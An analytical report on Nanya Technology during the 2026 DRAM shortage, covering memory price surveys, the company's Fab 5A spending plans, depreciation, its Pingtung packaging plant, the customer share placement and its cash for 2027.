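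On 1 December, 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reported that contract prices for PC memory had risen to another record, though weak PC demand had slowed the increase. The next day, 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reported that some buyers, including Chinese companies, were putting off purchases because the price was too high.

Little memory trades on the spot market, so a few anxious traders can move the price, and one weak month is poor evidence that the shortage is over. Falling DDR4 prices still matter more to Nanya than to its larger rivals. If spot memory becomes cheaper than contract memory, Nanya's customers will have good reason to refuse the next price increase. They can't buy a whole year's supply on the spot market, but they can buy a little there, use up their stock and wait.

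### How the surveys work and what they miss

A contract price survey collects suppliers' quotes and the prices that suppliers and large buyers agree on, so it depends on the two sides reaching deals. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2023* (2023) reports, for example, that Micron had released no quotes in October 2023 and that some buyers had rejected the first quotes from the two South Korean suppliers. The survey has few completed deals to record in such a month.

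Quotes can be well above what buyers eventually pay. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that in July 2026 suppliers signalled third-quarter increases of around 30%. The chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and sells modules, spoke of 20–30%. *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (TrendForce News, 2026) called this broadly in line with TrendForce's 13–18%, although the two ranges don't overlap. A module maker with chips in stock benefits when its customers expect higher prices.

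Price surveys also leave out the buyers who got no memory. TrendForce reported in January that most phone and PC brands could secure only 50–70% of the supply they had planned for the year, and that large module makers were receiving 30–50% of what they had requested. For a company that has to stop a production line, the contract price understates the cost of the shortage. Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources in October expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. The forecast probably refers to the supply left for customers without large contracts, since the makers' total output was still growing.

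Press reports differ on how long the price of PC memory has been rising. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) counted October as the nineteenth monthly record in a row. 이데일리 counted November as the eighth monthly increase, but its report the next day cited a run of ten months from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. One flat month in spring 2026 could explain the gap between eight and nineteen, since it would end a run of increases but leave the price at its record level. Nikkei may also follow a different chip. Several other reports repeat TrendForce's numbers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

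The forecasts have large errors. In May 2026, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised its estimate of the 2026 memory market, which includes flash storage, by 61% from its previous report, from US$551.6 billion to US$889.3 billion. TrendForce's big errors in this surge have all been underestimates. A forecaster who adjusts gradually is likely to overestimate when the market turns, so the forecast of 5–10% for early 2027 could easily be too high.

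### Why Nanya's price rose faster than the forecast

Nanya's average price rose by more than 60% in the second quarter of 2026, in line with TrendForce's forecast of a 58–63% rise for conventional DRAM. It rose by more than 60% again in the third quarter, although TrendForce had forecast a rise of 13–18%.

Nanya's revenue was US$2.61 billion in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, and rose 60% to nearly US$4.18 billion in the third. Shipments fell by a mid-single-digit percentage, so the average price in dollars rose by about 68%.

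TrendForce may have underestimated price increases across the whole market again, as it did in the winter, but the third-quarter results make a large error unlikely. In July it warned that suppliers might keep raising their quotes during the quarter, yet it kept its 13–18% forecast in its later report on second-quarter revenue. Total DRAM revenue grew 24.5% in the third quarter, according to 심's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (2026). If shipments were flat, the average price also rose 24.5%. Conventional DRAM prices could have risen somewhat more, since the total includes HBM, but nowhere near 68%.

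A better explanation is that Nanya's product mix differs from that of the overall market. TrendForce's average weights server and phone memory heavily. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* expected price increases of 13–18% for server DRAM and only 8–13% for phone memory. The company's July bulletin had already forecast that consumer DRAM prices would rise much faster than server DRAM prices. TechNews' *DRAM 漲勢仍是 H2 主旋律，NAND 進入高原整理* (2026) reported an industry view that DDR4 prices could rise by more than 30% in the quarter.

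DDR4 prices had also lagged the market. A TrendForce text reposted by the blog richstock put the second-quarter rise at 45–50% for consumer DRAM and 58–63% for conventional DRAM as a whole. Consumer DRAM would have had to rise about 26% in the third quarter to close that gap and match the market's rise that quarter, which is close to the 30% the industry expected for DDR4.

A 30% rise still leaves much of Nanya's increase unexplained. Its average price went to 1.68 times its second-quarter level, which is 29% higher than a 30% rise would have taken it (1.68 / 1.30 = 1.29). Lee's account of old contracts running out could explain the difference if Nanya's average price in the second quarter was about 77% of the going rate. That would be the case if Nanya sold a third of its bits at prices fixed two quarters earlier, when the market was at about a third of its second-quarter level, and the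 rest at the current price. It would also be the case if Nanya sold half its bits at 55% of the going rate and the rest at the full rate. Both are plausible after two quarters of such steep increases.

The jump in Nanya's July revenue also fits Lee's account. *Nanya Technology July revenue hits record as DDR4 contract prices surge* (Han, 2026) attributes the jump to DDR4 contract prices, but does not separate the effect of a higher market price from that of renewing old contracts.

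DDR4 prices may also have risen by more than 30%. Wccftech's *Memory Shortages Have Destroyed The Consumer Segment* reported figures from another research firm, SigmaIntel, which put a 16-gigabyte DDR4 module at US$207 in the second quarter, up from US$137 in the first. The second-quarter price works out to about US$13 per 8 gigabits, roughly half the US$25 that Sozinov reported for an 8-gigabit chip some months later. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different surveys, one covering finished modules and the other single chips, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the 30% estimate was low.

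A change in Nanya's product mix could have added a little. TrendForce said in July that Taiwanese makers were improving their product mix and starting to produce higher-density chips, though Lee said in October that Nanya was keeping its current mix.

Most of the gap therefore probably comes from old contracts and an unusually steep rise in DDR4 prices, and only a small part from TrendForce's forecast for the whole market being too low. The same contracts cannot produce this effect again. Nanya's third-quarter price reflects what the company earned, but projections of the 2027 memory market or Fab 5A's income based on it would start from too steep a rise.

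Events in the fourth quarter fit this reading. In early October, 三立新聞網's *DRAM合約價漲最高20%！「這記憶體大廠」明年EPS估衝120元 目標價曝光* reported increases of up to 20% in Nanya's contract prices, much closer to TrendForce's 10–15% for the market. Nanya's October revenue rose only 3%, but shipments fell that month, and many customers presumably paid a smaller increase or none, since 20% was the maximum.

### What the shortage costs phone and PC buyers

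TrendForce found that phone makers accepted almost any price for memory in the first half of 2026 but were bargaining hard with suppliers by the third quarter. They had begun raising phone prices and ordering memory more cautiously. PC makers had built up stocks, and more expensive memory was gradually raising the price of new laptops. In late October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026) reported a TrendForce forecast that laptop shipments would fall 9% in the fourth quarter, after falling 14% in the third.

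According to EconoTimes, Counterpoint also linked more expensive components to rising smartphone prices, which affect price-sensitive buyers in emerging markets more. Some of them may keep their old phones or buy second-hand.

Lost phone and PC sales also help ease the shortage, since they leave more memory for other buyers. TrendForce found that even some cloud companies have begun choosing server modules of 32 and 64 gigabytes instead of 96 and 128. So far, AI demand has absorbed the memory that phone and PC makers gave up, and contract prices have kept rising.

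Nanya is more exposed to this loss of demand than one would guess from its server sales. Many cheap phones use LPDDR4X, and most of what Nanya ships is still DDR4 and LPDDR4. High prices are shrinking one of the markets for Nanya's older memory. Phone makers that redesign their cheap models for LPDDR5 are unlikely to return to LPDDR4X when it becomes affordable again.

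## What the board decisions and building plans show

By early December 2026 Nanya's board had authorised the first phase of Fab 5A, but apparently not the 2027 budget. On 5 August it capped capital spending from 2026 to 2029 at NT$346.6 billion (about US$10.7 billion). It also raised the 2026 budget to at most NT$69.7 billion. TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Unveils Up to US$10.7B Fab 5A Investment Plan Through 2029* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper that called the project Nanya's largest investment ever and the largest single investment by Taiwan's DRAM industry in nearly two decades.

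### Approved and planned spending

| Item | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget | up to NT$69.7 billion | Approved on 5 August |
| Fab 5A, first phase, 2026–2029 | up to NT$346.6 billion | Approved on 5 August |
| Spending in 2027 | more than NT$200 billion | Internal plan, no approval announced |
| Fab 5A at full size | NT$480 billion or US$16 billion | Company estimates |
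| Packaging plant in Pingtung | no figure given | Land leased, ground broken |

The NT$346.6 billion is for a first phase of 35,900 wafers per month, according to SETN's *快訊／南亞科董事會 四大利多必看*. In October Lee said the factory would eventually have a capacity of 50,000 wafers per month and cost nearly NT$480 billion. The board has therefore authorised about 72% of both the capacity and the money. The rest depends on later votes, and Nanya has said it will expand beyond the first phase only as demand requires.

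Lee announced the 2027 figure in July, before the board had approved it, 吳 reported. On 3 December, 廖 (2026) reported Nanya's November revenue and the start of work in Pingtung in *南亞科11月驚人營收後 再曝1訊息*, but no decision on a 2027 budget. This is not a sign of trouble, because the vote could easily come after the year has begun. Nanya's board did not approve the 2021 budget until 26 February of that year, according to Taipei Times.

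The four-year ceiling also makes the annual vote less important, because the board has already accepted spending on roughly the scale of the 2027 plan. If the whole 2026 budget counts towards the ceiling, NT$276.9 billion remains for 2027 to 2029. Spending NT$200 billion in 2027 would leave about NT$77 billion for the other two years together. The board has yet to decide how much to spend in 2027.

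Nanya was placing large orders well before August. Nanya Technology's *Our Company Announces Acquisition of Machinery and Equipment* (2026) records a NT$3.66 billion order from ASML, the Dutch lithography machine maker, on 28 April. Nanya Technology's *Announcement Regarding the Company's Acquisition of Plant Equipment* (2026) lists another NT$1.25 billion of plant equipment from the engineering contractor CTCI. Both filings name the chairman as the approving authority and record no board resolution, so single orders of this size don't need a separate board vote.

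An approved ceiling is a poor forecast of what Nanya will spend. In 2020 the board approved up to NT$15.76 billion. That October, 林 reported that Lee was postponing NT$5 billion of it until 2021 because of market conditions, and Nanya spent NT$8.5 billion, just over half the ceiling. In 2024 Nanya cut its guidance from NT$26 billion to NT$20 billion, according to Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q3 2024 earnings summary*, and then spent NT$16.1 billion. In autumn 2025, according to Quartr, it still aimed to spend NT$16 billion that year, but it spent NT$13.4 billion.

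Nanya made the 2020 and 2024 cuts in weak markets, and it now has far more reason to build quickly. But the 2025 shortfall came while prices were already rising. The NT$200 billion is probably better read as the most Nanya hopes to spend in 2027 than as a middle estimate.

### Is it really four times as much?

Nanya's planned capital spending of NT$200 billion in 2027 is 3.8 times its earlier 2026 budget of NT$52 billion, the ratio behind the headlines about quadrupled spending. It is 2.9 times the revised 2026 budget of NT$69.7 billion and 15 times what Nanya spent in 2025.

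In January Nanya planned to spend NT$50 billion in 2026, Han and Strom reported in *Nanya Technology posts 4Q25 profit over NT$10 billion*. By April the budget was NT$52 billion. In May the chairman, Tzou Ming-jen, said spending would exceed that, according to DIGITIMES's *AI memory crunch pushes Nanya Technology toward 2027 fab ramp*. So in July, when Lee compared 2027 spending with the NT$52 billion budget, the company already expected to exceed that budget.

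Actual spending in 2026 could still be well below NT$69.7 billion. Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts the first quarter at NT$2.8 billion. To use the full budget, Nanya would have to spend more than NT$22 billion in each of the other three quarters, about eight times as much. If Nanya spends only NT$55 billion in 2026, NT$200 billion will be 3.6 times that total, close to the fourfold increase in the headline.

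The August increase of NT$17.7 billion was mostly for advance payments on equipment, TrendForce reported. Nanya might otherwise have paid part of this in 2027, so the change may raise 2026 spending and lower 2027 spending without adding any machines. The total for the two years is a steadier measure. It would be about NT$270 billion, nine times the NT$29.5 billion that Nanya spent in 2024 and 2025 combined.

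### A factory first planned in 2021

Nanya announced Fab 5A in April 2021, before the present shortage, as an NT$300 billion project with a two-level cleanroom and a capacity of 45,000 wafers per month. 林 (2021) reported that construction would begin at the end of that year and finish at the end of 2023, with the first 15,000 wafers per month in production in 2024. Nanya broke ground on 23 June 2022, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nanya Technology breaks ground on semiconductor fab in New Taipei* (2022). The company now expects to start its first wafers there in the second half of 2027.

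Construction time alone doesn't explain a gap of more than five years. VSMC, a joint venture of the chipmakers Vanguard and NXP, broke ground on a factory in Singapore in December 2024 and expects initial production in 2027, according to NXP's *Initial production slated for 2027* (2024). That factory will also use 300-millimetre wafers and is due to reach 55,000 wafers per month in 2029.

A shortage of money more likely explains the delay. The 2021 plan called for NT$300 billion over seven years, or about NT$43 billion a year. Nanya's total capital spending was NT$13–16 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, while it went through eleven straight quarters of losses. The company seems to have slowed the project until memory prices recovered.

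The delay has been expensive, because on the original schedule Nanya would have had at least 15,000 extra wafers per month to sell at 2026 prices. But it would also have had to bear the new factory's costs through two bad years, when its existing factory was already losing money on every bit. The project predates the 2026 price surge, since Nanya chose the site, size and general technology in 2021, but the surge gave the company the means and the motive to finish it fast.

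The schedule may have slipped again during 2026, though by less than before. In January, Nanya expected new capacity to gradually come into use in the first half of 2027. In May, Lee expected the new plant to contribute to production at the end of 2027 or in 2028, according to the news site Coinlive. The January date may have referred to the arrival of the machines, which Nanya has consistently scheduled for the first quarter of 2027. If not, the plan slipped by about half a year between January and May.

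Nanya's present schedule is:

- equipment installation from the first quarter of 2027
- first wafers in the second half of 2027
- 30,000 wafers per month in 2028
- 35,900 wafers per month in 2029
- 50,000 wafers per month in 2030.

In August the planned maximum was still 45,000, the same as in 2021. Lee gave the higher figure in October, SETN reported. The board has not funded the last step, which would add 14,100 wafers per month in about a year.

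### Cleanroom, machines and qualification

A speck of dust can ruin a memory cell, so the cleanroom has to be ready before the machines come in. It needs filtered air, steady temperature and humidity, and floors that hardly vibrate. Below and around it, contractors install the pipes, pumps and cables that supply very pure water, gases, chemicals and power. SemiMedia described this work as a key step before tool installation. Nanya planned to spend about NT$36 billion, or 70% of its original 2026 budget, on the cleanroom and other facilities, and the remaining 30% on wafer-processing equipment.

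The machines then arrive over many months, and engineers have to connect and calibrate each one. Each layer of a DRAM chip needs machines that deposit material, print a pattern, etch it and check the result. A wafer has to pass through the steps in order, so a missing machine of one type can hold up the whole line, and a factory with 90% of its equipment may produce very little.

Nanya doesn't fully control this stage. At its October briefing, it reported longer delivery times and higher prices for chipmaking equipment, according to SETN. The industry association SEMI forecasts that worldwide sales of such equipment will grow by 23.2% in 2026, to US$165.9 billion, and reach about US$229.5 billion a year by 2028. Even if Nanya spent the whole US$6.2 billion planned for 2027 on machines, that would equal less than 4% of the 2026 total. A customer of that size has little power to get its orders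 filled before those of larger chipmakers. Paying in advance is one way to reserve a delivery slot, which helps explain why the board approved the extra money in August instead of waiting for the 2027 budget.

The last step is qualification. Engineers run test wafers, measure what share of the chips work and adjust the machines until that share is high enough to sell the chips commercially. A wafer takes months to pass through a DRAM factory, so each round of testing and adjustment is slow. Customers then test the finished memory in their own products. 林 reported that Lee planned trial production on Nanya's first 10nm-class process for the fourth quarter of 2020 and expected revenue no earlier than the end of 2021.

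Fab 5A should be quicker than that because it can begin with a process that Nanya already runs. Even so, wafers started in the second half of 2027 will yield few chips for sale before the end of the year. Average output in 2028 could also be only half the target of 30,000 wafers per month if the factory doesn't reach that rate until December.

### The processes and extreme ultraviolet lithography

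Nanya plans to use four generations of its own technology at Fab 5A, called 1b, 1c, 1d and 1e. These labels are misleading in comparisons between companies. Nanya's 1b is its second 10nm-class process, after 1a, whereas Samsung's 1b is its fifth. Nanya's 1b is therefore a much older kind of technology than Samsung's.

Lee told shareholders in May 2024 that each new generation of Nanya's process raises the number of bits per wafer by about 30%, according to 魏. Three steps, from 1b to 1e, would multiply the bits per wafer by about 2.2 (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), so Fab 5A could in principle more than double its bit output without starting more wafers. But newer processes tend to need more steps and more expensive machines, which offsets some of the gain.

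One of those machines is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner. Lithography prints a chip's pattern by shining light through or off a master image onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced conventional scanners use 193-nanometre light, and chipmakers print smaller features with them by splitting one layer into several exposures, with extra etching and deposition in between. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so one exposure can replace several. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners.

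Nanya included EUV in the 2021 plan, and the August approval covers the purchase of EUV machines. The April order from ASML was probably for something else, because it came to about US$115 million and an EUV scanner usually costs a good deal more. Nanya has no record of mass production with EUV, so it will have to learn to use the machines while also filling a new factory.

The later processes are the riskier part of the plan. In May 2024 Lee expected trial production of 1c by the end of that year. In July 2026, more than eighteen months after that target, Nanya reported that 1c was in pilot production and that 1d would follow soon. Nanya said in April 2026 that its third and fourth 10nm-class generations and its EUV work were in line with the original plan, but 1c has not moved quickly. If 1c is late, the first phase can run on 1b, though it would then make fewer bits per wafer than planned,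 at a higher cost per bit.

### Compared with Nanya's present capacity

In May Nanya expected to add more than 30,000 wafers per month and increase capacity by 80–100% within two to three years, according to Coinlive.

The current capacity implied by these figures depends on whether Nanya was counting wafers or bits. If it was counting wafers, it now starts about 30,000 to 37,500 per month. If it was counting bits, the number is higher, because a 1b wafer holds more bits than an older one. Nanya's previous main process, 20nm, is two generations behind 1b, so at 30% more bits per generation, a 1b wafer holds about 1.7 times as many. In that case, 30,000 new wafers would match about 51,000 old ones, and Nanya could be starting 51,000 to 63,000 wafers per month today. The real figure may well lie between the two ranges, since Nanya uses both old and new processes.

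Either way, output grows by about the same amount. If 30,000 wafers add 80–100% to output, then 50,000 wafers on the same process add 133–167%. Nanya would make about two and a half times as much memory in 2030 as it does now, if it keeps its old factory running. Moving wafers to 1c or a later process would add more.

### The cost of each wafer of capacity

Chipmakers often compare factories by investment per wafer of monthly capacity. For the NT$346.6 billion first phase, that is about NT$9.7 million. The table converts currencies at NT$32.4 to the dollar, the rate implied by the August announcement, except for the 2021 plan, whose dollar amount comes from Wang's *Nanya to invest NT$300bn for new 12-inch fab*.

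| Estimate | Total | Wafers per month | Cost per monthly wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 5A, April 2021 | NT$300 billion (US$10.7 billion) | 45,000 | NT$6.7 million (US$237,000) |
| First phase, August 2026 | NT$346.6 billion (US$10.7 billion) | 35,900 | NT$9.7 million (US$298,000) |
| Full factory, August 2026 | US$16 billion (NT$518 billion) | 45,000 | NT$11.5 million (US$356,000) |
| Full factory, October 2026 | NT$480 billion (US$14.8 billion) | 50,000 | NT$9.6 million (US$296,000) |

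The two totals for the full factory do not match. At the August exchange rate, US$16 billion is NT$518 billion, which is NT$38 billion more than the NT$480 billion Lee gave in October for a factory with capacity for 5,000 more wafers per month. A simple explanation is that Nanya prepared both totals from the same budget at NT$30 to the dollar, which makes US$16 billion exactly NT$480 billion. It may also have found savings or left something out of the later figure, but higher equipment prices make savings unlikely.

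The larger total also looks odd beside the first phase, because the last 9,100 wafers of capacity would cost about NT$172 billion, or NT$19 million each, twice the per-wafer cost of the first 35,900. Adding machines to a finished building should normally be cheaper. The US$16 billion may include money spent before 2026, or later upgrades to 1d and 1e. Until Nanya publishes a breakdown, the estimate can't be narrowed beyond NT$9.6–11.5 million per wafer.

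Building the factory late has made it more expensive. The cost per wafer of monthly capacity is 44–73% higher than in the 2021 plan in New Taiwan dollars, and 25–50% higher in US dollars. DRAM factories also cost more than those for simpler chips. NXP's *VSMC to begin construction of 300mm fab in second half of 2024* (2024) puts the Singapore factory at about US$7.8 billion, or US$142,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, less than half the figure for Fab 5A. VSMC will make older kinds of chips, such as power-management chips, which need less precise equipment.

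If Nanya spends NT$69.7 billion in 2026 and NT$200 billion in 2027, the total will pay for capacity for about 28,000 wafers per month at the first-phase cost. Nanya wants 30,000 in 2028, and it had already spent some money on the building before 2026. NT$200 billion is therefore about what the schedule requires, and Nanya can't cut the 2027 budget by much and still reach its 2028 target.

### How the factory will raise later costs

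Nanya's depreciation ran at NT$2.86 billion a quarter in early 2026. At that rate, the company will fully depreciate the remaining NT$46.0 billion book value of its machinery in about four years. The old factory will therefore have few machines left to depreciate by 2030, when Fab 5A reaches full size.

The new depreciation charge depends on how long Nanya expects the equipment to last. Chipmakers commonly write off machines over five to ten years, and buildings over much longer. If NT$80 billion of the NT$480 billion goes into the building and its fixed installations, written off over 20 years, their depreciation would be NT$4 billion a year. The other NT$400 billion, spent on machines, would add NT$80 billion a year over five years, NT$50 billion over eight, or NT$40 billion over ten. Fab 5A would therefore add between NT$11 billion and NT$21 billion of depreciation every quarter, about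 four to seven times what the whole company charges now. Nanya's entire cost of goods in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$19.2 billion.

Whether this hurts Nanya depends on the price of memory. At full size and on the 1b process, the factory would make about one and a half times Nanya's present output, worth about NT$200 billion at third-quarter 2026 prices. The next table shows depreciation as a share of the factory's revenue at lower prices. In mid-2025, Nanya's price per bit was about a tenth of its third-quarter 2026 level.

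| Price per bit, compared with Q3 2026 | Quarterly revenue of Fab 5A | Machines last 5 years | 8 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | NT$200 billion | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Half | NT$100 billion | 21% | 13% | 11% |
| A quarter | NT$50 billion | 42% | 27% | 22% |
| A tenth | NT$20 billion | 105% | 67% | 55% |

If prices halved, the factory would still be very profitable before the cost of materials, power and staff. Even at a quarter of the 2026 price, it could probably make money if the machines last eight years or more. At mid-2025 prices it would almost certainly report a gross loss, since depreciation alone would take more than half its revenue. These rough figures leave out the extra memory bits from later processes, which would help, and assume that Nanya could sell everything it made, which is doubtful in a slump.

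Depreciation will also rise before Fab 5A reaches full output, because Nanya has to start depreciating each machine once it is ready for use. If the fab has machines for 30,000 wafers per month in early 2028 but starts only 15,000, depreciation per wafer will be twice what it would be at full capacity. Nanya's gross margin could therefore fall in 2028 even if memory prices don't change.

Low memory prices would not necessarily stop the factory once Nanya has paid for it. The company would do better to keep producing as long as sales covered materials, power and wages, even at a reported loss. Its chance to limit losses comes earlier, when it decides how many machines to order. Building in phases helps, but most of the spending for the first phase falls in 2026 and 2027, before Nanya can know the price of memory in 2028.

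### The packaging plant in Pingtung

Nanya has also started on a second site, at the Pingtung Science Park in southern Taiwan. It has leased 18.6 hectares there and recently held a groundbreaking ceremony, 廖 reported on 3 December. At least at first, the plant will package memory rather than make ordinary DRAM wafers. It will stack and join whole wafers, connecting them with through-silicon vias, vertical wires that run through the chips.

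Nanya needs these steps for its customised AI memory. Doing them in-house would end its reliance on outside suppliers, who presumably take part of the profit. The plant could therefore matter more to Nanya's AI plans than Fab 5A, which will make conventional DRAM. The plant is also more speculative, because Nanya has so far delivered only small quantities of this memory.

Reports of the October briefing differ on when the plant will open. 三立新聞網 (SETN) reported that volume production would start in the second half of 2028. In two other reports the same day, it said that equipment installation would start in that half-year, wafer bonding would be introduced at the end of 2028, and the plant would be completed in 2029. The later dates are more believable because a plant can hardly install its machines, qualify them and reach volume production within six months.

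Nanya will build the Pingtung plant in phases, and the reports of the briefing and the groundbreaking don't give its cost. The board set its NT$346.6 billion ceiling for the first phase of Fab 5A, so the ceiling probably doesn't include Pingtung or any new test capacity. At the August meeting, the board also agreed to bid for a test building, according to DIGITIMES's *南亞科加速5A新廠建置 資本支出上調34%至697億元* (2026).

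Pingtung may eventually become more than a packaging site. In August, 東森美洲電視's *南亞科擴DRAM新廠！投資金額超過3000億林口廠* reported that Nanya planned new wafer factories in Yunlin and Pingtung, at a total cost of more than NT$300 billion. Nanya has not announced approval for these factories, but its December statement mentions long-term DRAM research, production and manufacturing at the Pingtung site alongside packaging, so a wafer factory there is possible. For now, Nanya has committed only to a lease and the start of construction, which is a much smaller commitment than a second Fab 5A would be.

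## What the contracts and financing show

By the end of June 2026, Nanya held almost enough cash to pay for its whole 2027 plan. About two-fifths of that cash came from four customers that bought shares in April, so Nanya never has to repay it. Its supply contracts protect it less, because many last only three months and the prices in at least some of them fall as well as rise with the market.

### Four customers bought a tenth of the company

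Nanya sold 351.6 million new shares to a few chosen investors in a private placement at NT$223.9 each and received NT$78.72 billion on 8 April, according to its first-quarter accounts.

| Investor | Shares (millions) | Amount paid (NT$ billion) | Share of Nanya |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | 138.7 | 31.05 | 4.0% |
| Cisco | 71.5 | 16.01 | 2.1% |
| Solidigm | 71.4 | 15.98 | 2.1% |
| Kioxia | 70.0 | 15.67 | 2.0% |
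| Total | 351.6 | 78.72 | 10.2% |

TrendForce's *NAND Leaders Bet on Taiwan’s DRAM Maker* (2026) gives the share numbers, and Evertiq's *Kioxia, Solidigm and SanDisk invests in Nanya Technology* (2026) gives the same numbers for the three drive makers. At NT$223.9 a share, the 3,450 million shares outstanding after the sale were worth about NT$772 billion (US$24 billion), which implies the company was worth NT$694 billion without the new money.

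The investors paid roughly the market price. They bought at about 1% below that day's close of NT$226.5, according to Focus Taiwan's *SK Hynix, 3 other tech giants to take stakes in Nanya Technology* (2026). The price was 15% below the 30-day average, according to Longport's *$1 Billion Investment! Sandisk Acquires 139 Million Shares of Nanya Technology*. That average must have been about NT$263, so the shares had already dropped well below it. They opened 10% higher the next morning, according to Reuters' *Nanya Technology shares surge 10% after $2.5 billion fundraising* (2026).

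The investors paid about 4.5 times what Nanya earned per share in the first nine months of 2026, which 三立新聞網 reported as NT$49.28. That price looks low now, but they bought in March, before anyone knew how far memory prices would rise over the next two quarters, and investors usually pay a low multiple for profits that may not last.

Nanya sought outside money before the DRAM shortage made it highly profitable. Its shareholders approved a private placement on 28 May 2025, during its eleventh straight quarter of losses. The board did not approve the share issue until 25 March 2026, when the company was earning far more and could ask a higher price for its shares.

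Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act generally bars the investors from reselling their privately placed shares on the open market for three years, though it allows some private sales to other qualified investors. The restriction lasts until April 2029, the year in which Fab 5A should complete its first phase. It doesn't oblige anyone to buy memory.

### Why makers of solid-state drives need DRAM

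A solid-state drive stores data in flash memory, which can't overwrite a single piece of data in place. The drive writes the new version elsewhere and later erases the old one, along with a large block of other data. It therefore needs a table of where each piece of data currently is, and it consults that table for almost every request. Many drives keep the table in DRAM, which is hundreds of times faster than flash. The DRAM can also hold incoming data briefly before the drive writes it to flash.

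If a drive tracks its data in 4-kilobyte pieces and uses 4 bytes to record where each piece is, the table of locations is a thousandth the size of the drive's capacity. A 16-terabyte server drive of this kind needs about 16 gigabytes of DRAM, as much as an ordinary laptop. If the manufacturer can't get that DRAM, it can't ship the drive, even though the flash inside costs far more.

Kioxia's usual DRAM suppliers ran short after the autumn of 2025, and it had to buy on the spot market and elsewhere at high prices, according to a Nikkei report cited by TrendForce. Its investment in Nanya, its first in a memory manufacturer, came with a long-term supply agreement. The two companies are also developing a new type of DRAM together, according to 三立新聞網's *工程師盜竊HKMG技術 南亞科說明*. SanDisk also signed a supply agreement, which Longport describes as lasting several years. Cisco needs DRAM for network equipment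 rather than drives.

Solidigm is an unusual customer for Nanya because its parent, SK hynix, makes DRAM itself. The most likely explanation is that SK hynix can earn more by using its wafers for HBM and server DDR5 than by making older memory for Solidigm, so the group buys the older memory from Nanya.

Liu Pei-chen, an economist quoted by Focus Taiwan, offered another explanation, that SK hynix would use Nanya's technology to develop HBM. This is less convincing because Nanya makes no standard HBM, SK hynix is a leading supplier of it, and a 2% stake gives little claim on a company's technology.

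It isn't certain that Solidigm has a supply agreement. Tom's Hardware named only SanDisk and Kioxia as having signed one. StorageNewsletter's *Nanya Technology Announces Private Placement Subscription by Solidigm* (2026) gives the number of shares, the price and the use of the money, but doesn't mention memory supply. Neither does its *Nanya Technology Announces Private Placement Subscription by Sandisk Technologies* (2026), though SanDisk does have an agreement.

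The investors' shares are better understood as a way to gain access to Nanya's memory, since they have not obviously made it cheaper. *DDR4 shortage tightens as Nanya capacity fills and prices climb* (Han, 2026) reports that in June, major shareholders and other customers were competing for Nanya's limited third-quarter output and pushing up contract prices. SanDisk owns 4% of Nanya, so it recovers at most NT$4 through its stake for every extra NT$100 it pays for memory.

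### The cash for 2027

Quartr's summary of the second quarter gives two figures for Nanya's cash at the end of June, NT$198.4 billion and NT$216.8 billion. The smaller is almost certainly cash minus borrowings, because Quartr's figure for the end of March matches that calculation. Nanya's accounts for that date showed NT$86.3 billion of cash and NT$17.8 billion of bank loans and bonds, and Quartr gives the difference, NT$68.5 billion.

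| NT$ billion | Cash minus borrowings | All cash |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | 68.5 | 86.3 |
| Private placement | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Free cash flow, April to June | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Other changes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| End of June 2026 | 198.4 | 216.8 |

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending. The "other changes" are what remains after the known items, and probably come from exchange rates and a little new borrowing. They can't include the NT$4.65 billion dividend that the board approved in March, so Nanya probably paid it after June.

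The NT$198.4 billion is close to the NT$200 billion planned for 2027, but Nanya has to finish its 2026 capital spending first. Its 2026 budget left up to NT$67 billion to spend after the first quarter. Profits since June should easily cover that. If fourth-quarter net income matches the third quarter's NT$87.6 billion, Nanya will earn about NT$175 billion in the second half.

From this, Nanya has to subtract the NT$67 billion, the dividend, and perhaps NT$30 billion for unpaid customer bills, which grow with revenue. It also owes tax on its first-half profits, probably about NT$15 billion. In the first quarter it recorded a tax expense of NT$5.66 billion but paid only NT$0.03 billion, because a Taiwanese company whose profits jump pays most of the tax the following May. These deductions leave roughly NT$260 billion for 2027, after deducting all borrowings.

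On this estimate, Nanya can pay for the whole 2027 plan without earning anything that year. It would still have about NT$60 billion, enough to cover most of the NT$77 billion left under the board's ceiling for the first phase of Fab 5A. The Pingtung plant and the upkeep of the old factory would need more money.

Without the placement, the estimate would be about NT$180 billion, and one decent quarter in 2027 would make up the shortfall. In hindsight, Nanya could have managed without selling the shares, but that was much less clear in March, when it had NT$68.5 billion after borrowings and had just earned NT$26 billion in its best quarter so far.

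Nanya could also borrow. In January 2025 it signed a five-year loan agreement for NT$25 billion with a group of banks. At the end of March 2026 it owed NT$13.8 billion in long-term loans, at an interest rate of about 1.9%. The agreement requires total liabilities to stay below twice the company's tangible net worth, and in March they were about a quarter of tangible net worth.

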